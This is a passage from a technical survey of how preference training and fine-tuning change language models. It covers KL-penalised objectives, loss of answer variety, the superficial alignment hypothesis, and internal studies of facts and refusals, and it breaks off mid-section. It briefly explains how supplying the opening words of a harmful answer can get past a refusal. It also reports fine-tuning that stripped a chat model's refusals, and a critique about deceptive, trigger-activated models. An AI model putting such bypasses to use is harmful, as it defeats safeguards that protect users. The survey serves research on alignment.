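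This protects knowledge less than it may seem to. Suppose a fifth answer starts with a probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 1$, its reward would have to exceed Sydney's by 12.4 to make it equally likely, which corresponds to raters preferring it 250,000 times for every time they prefer Sydney. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 1.24 is enough, which corresponds to raters choosing it 78% of the time. In principle, a small $\beta$ can turn an answer that the model would practically never give into its default. Mathematically this is still "selection", but a user would find it hard to distinguish from teaching the model something new.

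### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities given evidence. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated distribution. This evidence is about which answers raters reward, so it is evidence about the capital of Australia only to the extent that raters know what the capital is.

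On this reading, the penalty is essential to the method. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or split it among answers that tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The developer may choose the wrong target, as with the rater who rewards "Sydney", or choose the right target and fail to reach it.

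They point out that filtering the starting model's answers can imitate the target without any training. In the example, the filter would keep every answer with a reward of 2, 37% of those with a reward of 1, and 5% of those with a reward of −1. The remaining answers would have the proportions in the table. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot add or destroy knowledge. If RLHF followed the formula, its output would be indistinguishable from the filter's.

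### Where real training departs from the formula

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives its formula by assuming that a model can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. But RLHF works by changing a network's weights, and a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training that makes "Canberra" more likely after one question may also make it more likely after other questions about Australia, where it may be wrong, or change answers about facts that no rater looked at. A formula based on that assumption can't predict these side effects.

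Korbak and colleagues note that a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case when answers are either valid or invalid. The ideal model would drop the invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their old proportions. If the network can't represent that model and $\beta$ is small, the objective favours models that repeat a few safe answers. Training can then remove most of the starting model's variety, even with a penalty that developers add to preserve that model. This prediction is qualitative, so the paper does not establish how often this happens.

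Training also uses a limited number of prompts, and its effects have to carry over to others. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which they do. The gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof requires "feature coverage", which roughly means that the data represent the features of answers that the reward depends on. Feedback on chatty questions about geography may not meet that condition for questions about medicine.

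Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes during training, and an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly never come up. In practice, this is why it seldom brings out facts that the model is very unlikely to state, even if the formula permits it. DPO can avoid this limit because the developer can use preferred answers written by people or other models. If the preferred answers came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on them, which is ordinary SFT and can teach facts.

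Answers can also disappear by chance, since the KL penalty does little to prevent it. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, explains that the penalty applies to answers the new model gives that were unlikely before, but not to valid answers it has stopped giving. In the example with the first rater, a model that never gave the hedged answer and kept the other three in the same proportions to one another would score 1.03 instead of 1.08. The divergence would be infinite if measured in the opposite direction, from the old model to the new one. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), developers don't train with the opposite direction because it requires samples from the ideal model, which nobody has.

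Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that margin-based losses such as DPO's specify only the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often and 14% of the probability has moved to answers that no rater compared.

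### Why answers become more alike

Post-trained models give less varied answers than base models, an effect researchers call mode collapse. Some of this loss is intended, as when a model stops answering questions with quiz questions. But variety also disappears among equally good answers, even though the formula would preserve their old proportions.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so among equally good answers they may prefer the one that sounds most ordinary. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

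$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The model's own probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ serves as the measure of how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution gives

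$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good, training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power $\gamma$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, so an answer that was 2.5 times as likely as the other becomes 6.25 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect stronger.

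To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt and having the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models. The raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more probable than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less probable. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

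The correlation is solid, but its interpretation is less certain. A correct answer can still ramble, and rambling text is both improbable and unhelpful, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. Zhang and colleagues did not match the answers on correctness in the four other datasets, and in one of them GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements. We also can't infer the strength of the sharpening from the estimates of $\alpha$, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the test used the average per token, which is on a very different scale.

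Typicality bias can't explain the loss of variety before preference training. Zhang and colleagues had each saved version of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, from 0 to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored 20.8%, and the version after preference training with DPO scored 10.8%. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger drop in points came from SFT, which doesn't use comparisons between answers.

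How much variety each training stage removes depends on the recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order. Most of the variety disappeared during SFT in the line that learned to reason before answering, and during DPO in the line that learned to follow instructions directly. The paper suggests that the breadth of the SFT data accounts for this difference. The answers lost variety in meaning rather than in wording. On a few maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

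Even with a fair set of raters, the model's answers would not match the spread of their opinions. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the trained model inherits any imbalance in the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives view A 99% of the time and view B 1%, and 60% of raters prefer B. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives view B only 1.5% of the time.

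### Are the missing answers still there?

Whether the rarer answers are gone or only improbable matters for what the model still knows. Zhang and colleagues brought many of them back simply by asking models for five answers with a probability for each, a technique they call verbalized sampling. In one test, a model that had to begin a story with "Without a goodbye" wrote three versions in a row in which a woman named Elara vanishes from her bed. When asked for several stories with probabilities, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

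With this prompt, the DPO version of Tülu 3 recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems, against 24% with an ordinary prompt. The weights were the same, so preference training cannot have erased that variety. Some of the gain may come from writing the answers in a single response, though, because the earlier jokes are then in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for five jokes 2.93, and a request for five jokes with probabilities 3.01, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list.

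A test with US states partly avoids this objection. When models were asked to name a state, their answers were mostly California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for the probability of each state, its answers closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The model had information about the less common states but rarely used it when naming just one.

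*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the even distribution correctly. On some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as probable as its rival. A user can't undo an imbalance that large by sampling again, so someone who saw only the model's choices would have no reason to think it knew of any alternative. The paper attributes the problem to post-training aimed at following instructions.

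### Why the opening words change most

So far each answer has counted as a single unit, but a model writes it token by token, and feedback does not affect all tokens equally. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that penalises harmful answers. The push that position $t$ in an answer receives from this penalty is determined by

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

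averaged over the possible texts before that position. Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $h_t$ is the harm to be expected from the full answer once the model has written $y_t$. The second term is the change in the weights $\theta$ that would make that token more probable. The covariance is large if the choice of token strongly affects how harmful the answer will turn out, and zero if it makes no difference.

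Suppose a model asked for a dangerous recipe refuses if its answer begins with "Sorry" and gives the recipe if it begins with "Sure". Training pushes the first word strongly towards "Sorry", because that word determines whether the answer is harmful. If every continuation of "Sure" is equally harmful, training doesn't push the later words at all. Young calls the point after which nothing can change the outcome the harm horizon, and proves that the training signal beyond it is exactly zero. More data or longer training would not help, because the objective doesn't reward changing those words.

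This would explain an earlier experimental finding that safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a response. It would also explain why an attacker can often get past a refusal by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue, since the model still encodes the answer and training made only its opening unlikely.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same concentration on early tokens for SFT and DPO, which Young's proof does not directly cover. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on preference data with the answers cut off at various points. They found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mostly in the early tokens, so the pattern is not limited to refusals.

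A language model uses the same weights to produce every word, so training that changes the first word also changes the weights behind later ones. An appendix to Young's paper shows that later words can shift as a side effect. Young proves that these shifts are unrelated to harm, but this leaves open whether they alter facts.

The proof also applies to any other score that raters give to a complete answer, including one for factual accuracy. If raters who know the capital of Australia compare "The capital is Canberra" with "The capital is Sydney", the last word determines the reward, so the entire training signal applies to that word. Feedback about accuracy acts directly on the words that state the fact, whereas feedback about safety may leave most of a dangerous answer unchanged.

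## How much of a released model's behaviour can be drawn out of its base model?

If post-training mostly changes a model's default answers, its base model should be able to behave much like the released assistant, given a suitable prompt or a little extra training. Researchers have tested this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, since 2023. Their results depend on the behaviour they measured. A base model picks up an assistant's tone and refusals very easily, but it picks up the assistant's skill at arithmetic much less easily.

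### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesised in *LIMA* that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with users. They therefore predicted that a fairly small set of examples would be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

To test this prediction, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and picked the other 50 from an existing dataset. They trained the resulting model, LIMA, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and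 at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in the other 57% of cases. Only the Alpaca model shared LIMA's base model. The other comparisons mix differences in pretraining with differences in post-training, so they can't show how much either contributed.

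An early online critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that Zhou and colleagues had run no benchmark tests and had relied on which answers people liked. It also argued that fine-tuning on a few good examples can't rule out a deceptive model. Base models learn from text by deceptive people as well as helpful and honest ones, and the examples fit a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger just as well as they fit an honest helper. A reader replied that the hypothesis doesn't imply that bad answers are ruled out. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not said what counts as "sufficiently" tuned, and that a model which responds safely 80% of the time might qualify. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten that had malicious intent.

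### Comparing the two models word by word

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* tested this more directly. The researchers had a post-trained model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the post-trained model had chosen. With Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model ranked the name of the breed first, along with most of the details about its weight and length. Two other pairs of models, in which the post-trained model had gone through SFT only, gave similar results.

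In this test, the base model always continues from the assistant's own words. Suppose it instead wrote the whole answer itself, always picking the most probable token. If the disagreements were evenly spread, it would diverge from the assistant's answer after four or five tokens on average. In practice it would diverge sooner, because the disagreements cluster at the start. The percentages also count every token equally, although replacing "can" with "cannot" reverses an answer. Still, like the truncated passages in WikiProfile, the test shows that the base model can produce many facts once it has the right text before them.

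The researchers then supplied the right opening with a prompt called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers acknowledge the question, list points in detail and close with a summary. On 1,000 varied instructions, strong base models given this prompt matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat in ratings of helpfulness, clarity and four other qualities.

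### Several answers folded into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined how post-training changes the range of a model's answers. They asked Llama 2 7B and its Chat version 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times. On the disputed topics, the base model usually argued for either yes or no, and its position varied more between attempts. The Chat model mostly presented both sides every time. Its answers were about eleven times as long and more alike. Two of them shared 36% of their distinct words, compared with 17% for the base model.

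Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which repeated attempts produce different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of views. To check whether useful information had been lost, they had GPT-4 rate each base answer to the open questions for helpfulness and for how much of its information also appeared in the Chat answer. When the Chat answer left information out, the base answer containing it was usually unhelpful.

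GPT-4 may have rated some of those answers unhelpful for their style rather than their content. The result also depends on the kind of prompt. An answer about a disputed topic can present several views, but a poem can't include the other poems the model might have written. That may be why Zhang and colleagues found a real loss of variety in poems.

In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model reproduce the Chat model's answers. Adding the Chat model's answers to other questions to the prompt helped, and answers to similar questions helped more. They got the closest match when they also included a GPT-4 summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate. On the open questions, the best of the base model's five attempts then shared 33% of its words with the Chat answer, while two Chat answers shared 34% with each other. On the disputed topics, the figures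 were 31% and 36%.

They conclude that the Chat model's behaviour was already available in the base model. This is convincing for style but much less so for content, because the summary already contained the main points and the base model only had to write them up. They also compare the base model's best attempt with the Chat model's average, and a factual error barely affects word overlap, since replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a long answer changes only one word.

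### Changing only the last layer

A language model's last step is its output layer, a grid of numbers that turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, changed this layer and nothing else. The earlier layers, which combine information from different words, stayed as pretraining had left them. If $f_b(x)$ stands for the base model's final activations on a text $x$, and $W_b$ for its output layer, the changed model computes

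$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

Chen and colleagues adjusted the correction $\Delta W$ until the resulting token probabilities were as close as possible to those of the Chat model on the same text. They call whatever this correction can reproduce "superficial knowledge". For Llama 2 7B, they compared it with the URIAL prompt and with fine-tuning on the LIMA examples:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved (%) | Toxicity score | Harmful replies (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
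|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 0.77 | 66 | 34 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9 | 0.00 | 7 | 41 |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA examples | 5.8 | 0.86 | 84 | 42 |
| With a changed output layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 66 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 68 |

The changed output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. Across the 7B model and a 13B model, it reproduced 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness (94% in the 7B model and 67% in the 13B model).

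One of the maths problems shows a limit of the correction. A customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, spending $204, $160 and $330 on them. The base model ignored the quantities, added up the prices per dozen and answered $203. With the changed output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out all three amounts correctly, but added them up to $894. The Chat model followed much the same steps and got the right answer, $694. The new opening led the model to work step by step, which was most of what it needed, but the correction did not fix the addition. A count of changed tokens would give no more weight to the 6 that makes the Chat model's answer right than to a greeting such as "Hello".

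Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples made harmful replies more common, presumably because the model learned to answer questions, including harmful ones. This supports the early critic's doubts about LIMA's safety, though a hidden deceiver isn't needed to explain the result. The comparison between methods is uneven, however, because Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on questions from the same four collections they used for testing, while the LIMA examples and the URIAL prompt are meant for general use.

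They also built a version of the correction that works on token scores instead of activations, which lets them move it between models. They learned it from the 7B models and attached it to the 13B base model. Harmful replies fell from 80% to zero, and true and informative answers rose from 23% to 55%, the same share as with the 13B model's own changed output layer. A correction learned from smaller models is unlikely to contain many facts that the larger one lacks, so most of the extra true answers probably drew on what the 13B model had already learned.

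The same correction could also repair an assistant damaged by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 7B Chat model on a small dataset that changed its identity raised its rate of harmful replies from zero to 96%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, stayed at about 46.5%. Attaching the correction lowered the rate to 8%. Refusals can apparently be removed and restored with little effect on what the model can recall in an exam. Since Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, none of these results shows which of the two produced its refusals.

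### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the kind of benchmark test that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new maths problems and the other solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it rated the LIMA copy's answers better on 84.4% of the problems.

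A preference test can therefore miss a threefold difference in accuracy, at least when the judge is GPT-4o and the less accurate model writes more like a chatbot. But on questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o chose the more accurate copy in 57% of cases and the LIMA copy in 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples for maths, coding, instruction following and two-fact questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. A model's score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

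$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, every doubling of the examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 5, for instance, each doubling would raise the score by about 15%. The law must break down eventually, because no score can exceed 100%. The largest training set had only 15,000 examples, but up to that size they found no sign that a few hundred were enough.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what the extra examples improved. About 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors that training could remove, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. They take this as evidence that post-training improves reasoning, though they allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. We can't tell from their statistics which explanation is right. For maths, total errors tracked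 reasoning errors very closely ($r^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they tracked formatting errors almost as closely (0.93), and each figure comes from only a few versions of one model.

Their test of new facts is clearer. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song that year, and a two-step question, such as who the father of the artist with that song is. They fine-tuned the base model on the events and the direct questions. Its score rose from 8% to 65% on the direct questions and from 12% to 37% on the two-step ones.

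The first increase may be little more than memorisation, because the model had trained on those questions. The two-step questions were new to it. To answer "Billy Ray Cyrus", it had to combine a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining. A copy that had first practised two-step questions about older events did better still, going from 27% to 55%. This practice had raised its score on the direct questions from 8% to 32% before it trained on any of the news events. Perhaps it had become better at guessing, or at giving an answer at all.

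So fine-tuning can add facts that a model can use. This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", and adding facts from a hundred news items doesn't contradict that. The experiments used only SFT, so they don't show whether training on ratings can add facts in the same way.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

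Much of this dispute is about how little training counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes to settle it by measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs well.

Take a task such as solving grade-school maths problems. A computer program that attempts it has a score, namely the average share of problems it gets right. The complexity of the task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

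$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\operatorname{length}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of the problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to deal with ordinary English as well as arithmetic. Now suppose the program can use a model's weights, $\theta$, free of charge. Only the additions count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\operatorname{length}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

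The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

No general method can compute the shortest possible length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program, which contained either a prompt, training examples on which the model fine-tuned itself when the program ran, or a correction to the weights. They used the model to compress the text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its pretraining loss in different units, so text that the model already predicts well adds almost nothing to the length.

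They tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Given only the question, these base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. In the programs that use a prompt, the Python script takes up 3,704 bits, so if this was one of them, the compressed prompt took up about 80 bytes. Nobody can teach a model arithmetic in so little space, so it must have learned most of the skill already. It is therefore risky to treat every rise in a benchmark score as new ability, including the rises that Raghavendra and colleagues measured.

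Raising the score further took a much longer program. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4%, six percentage points more than the 545-byte program, but was about 280 times as long. It was still far smaller than the model, whose 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 400,000 times as much.

These scores depended on pretraining. When Olmo3 7B started from random weights, none of the programs raised its maths score above 1.1%, while the best program for the pretrained version reached 67.6%. But some of the best programs were long. Olmo3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its highest maths score, and about 3 megabytes to reach its highest score in following instructions such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3's maths score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of SmolLM3, so its best program amounted to a complete replacement for its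 weights.

With the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made hardly any difference. For maths, post-training reduced the program length needed by a factor of about 500 for Olmo3 7B and about five million for SmolLM3. This quantifies the difference between encoding and salience, since performance that used to require a long program now needs only a short one or none.

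Some of this reduction has a more ordinary explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training data included training material for the maths and instruction tests. The pretrained versions also came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. SmolLM3 was then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training, and Olmo3 7B on another 150 billion, so the measured effect of post-training includes the effect of this text. SmolLM3's best maths score among the programs they tried also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the later training did more than make already achievable scores easier to reach.

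### How much room a small change leaves

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their measure to answer the critics. They argue that scores can keep rising with more examples without contradicting the hypothesis, because the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. They also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what an output layer can do. When they trained only that layer, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their best ones. These replies are fair, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, so almost any result could count in its favour.

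A short program can also contain new facts. The sentence about Miley Cyrus that Raghavendra and colleagues used for training has about 150 characters, so a program of 151 kilobytes has room for a thousand like it, even without compression. Adding 151 kilobytes to a model can't replace what it learned from trillions of tokens, but it could easily change what the model states about particular people or events.

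The hypothesis therefore survives only as a claim about quantity, that pretraining supplies nearly all the information behind an assistant's answers and a comparatively small addition brings out much of its skill. The results on arithmetic and the news events show that the addition is more than style. Like OpenAI's argument from scale, this claim doesn't settle whether the addition damages the model's knowledge, because a model could lose thousands of facts and still write pleasant answers and solve grade-school maths problems.

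## What changes inside the model, and what stays the same?

Researchers with the weights of both a base model and its post-trained version can compare their internals. Their results suggest that post-training changes a great many weights but largely preserves how the model handles common facts, while how it refuses requests changes much more. Most of these studies use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Many compare a base model with a finished assistant, so researchers can seldom separate the effect of human feedback from that of SFT.

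### How many weights move

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from before and after a single stage of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001.

| Training stage | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 |
| DPO on Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 81.4 |
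| DPO on Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | 95.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V3, without SFT | 86.0 |
| SFT on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, using the model's own answers | 91.2 |
| DPO on Zephyr 7B, using unfamiliar answers | 7.7 |

SFT usually changed nearly all of a model's weights, while DPO and reinforcement learning left most of them unchanged. The difference seems to come from the training text rather than the method. SFT changed few weights when the model trained on answers it had written itself, and DPO changed nearly all of them when the answers were unlike the model's own. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them requires only small adjustments. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, had almost no effect on how many weights changed. In one test, 69.8% of the weights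 stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Which weights change depends partly on the starting model. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting model did at least as well as the first run's model on each of five tests.

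The change is larger than the percentages suggest. The 18.6% of weights that DPO changed in Tülu 3 8B are about 1.5 billion numbers, and changes of this kind are spread over all the layers. The models store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a small update. Since rounding affects SFT too, the comparison still indicates that SFT moved the weights further than DPO did.

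Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. That is plausible, but the number of changed weights doesn't show what the changes do. Researchers have to trace the model's activations to learn that.

### Steering around toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced the effect of DPO through GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, which computes

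$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations at the current word. Neuron $i$ compares them with a fixed pattern $k_i$. If they match well, the function $\sigma$ gives a large number, and the neuron multiplies a second fixed pattern, $v_i$, by that number and adds the result to the activations. Each $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. For example, one in GPT-2 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

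To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about half a million online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They picked the 128 patterns $v_i$ whose directions were closest to the probe's. Subtracting just one of these patterns from the activations in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the patterns influence what the model writes.

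DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Before DPO, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity. Afterwards, it wrote "work" and went on to express admiration for the person's work. It also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

Yet the 128 patterns had hardly changed. DPO had shifted the activations that reach these neurons by $\delta$, so neuron $i$ now computes $\sigma((x+\delta)\cdot k_i)$, which is usually smaller than before. The shift is the sum of many tiny changes to neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on these prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so it still adds a little of its pattern $v_i$ with the sign reversed. Together, these small contributions move the activations away from the patterns that activate the toxic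 neurons.

Training suppressed an output here but left the machinery that produces it in place. This was an easy case, though, and no raters took part. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations, and the researchers used the same probe to pick out the toxic neurons and to guide the writing of the toxic continuations. DPO therefore had to reduce nearly the same property that the researchers then looked for inside the model.

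Lee and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty kept the weight changes so small. The later test with and without the penalty is evidence against this, although it measured how many weights changed, not by how much.

### Where the facts are

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for facts in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used activation patching. A model first reads four examples of true and false statements with the right verdicts, and then "The city of Seattle is in France. This statement is:". It should answer "FALSE". The researchers patch in activations from "The city of Paris is in France", one word and one layer at a time, and measure

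$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means the copied activations carried the information that distinguishes Paris from Seattle. Averaging the results over many pairs of statements gives a map of where the information matters. For the city statements, it mattered at the city, the country and the last word of the prompt.

The base and post-trained versions had almost the same maps. For Llama, the correlation between them was 0.981 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements, including number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. For Mistral, it was 0.984 to 0.999. Versions that had only gone through SFT gave similar results, with one exception. On negated statements about Spanish words, Mistral's SFT version gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false, and its map did not resemble the base model's. Du and colleagues reasonably discount this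 case, since patching can't locate a fact in a model that fails the task.

Some of the agreement comes from the test itself. Any model that can do the task has to pick up information at the city's name and use it at the last word. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, so positions that matter little agree exactly. Two maps can therefore correlate highly and still differ a lot at some positions. On statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the two Llama maps correlated at 0.98 but differed by half the full scale at one position. The maps make a wholesale reorganisation unlikely, but they do not rule out smaller changes.

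Most of these statements were unrelated to the post-training data, which might be why the maps stayed the same. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the test with statements from the example answers used to train the SFT versions. The correlations were again about 0.997 or higher. But these statements include "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", which the base model had surely learned already. A fact that first appears in post-training could still be stored somewhere else.

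Copying activations from one version of a model into the other is a more demanding test. Activations from the base model nearly always changed the post-trained model's verdict just as its own activations would have. Copying in the opposite direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model can still use the base model's representations of facts, but has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

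If post-training changed only the output layer, the activations would be interchangeable in both directions. They aren't, so post-training must reach further into the network than the correction Chen and colleagues used to imitate Llama 2 Chat. The new representations don't necessarily contain new facts. The post-trained model may represent the same fact in a different form, or mix it with information about the kind of answer to give, and either change could disrupt the base model's later layers.

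### The truth direction carries over, the refusal direction mostly doesn't

To find a direction for truth, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activations on false statements from the average activations on true ones:

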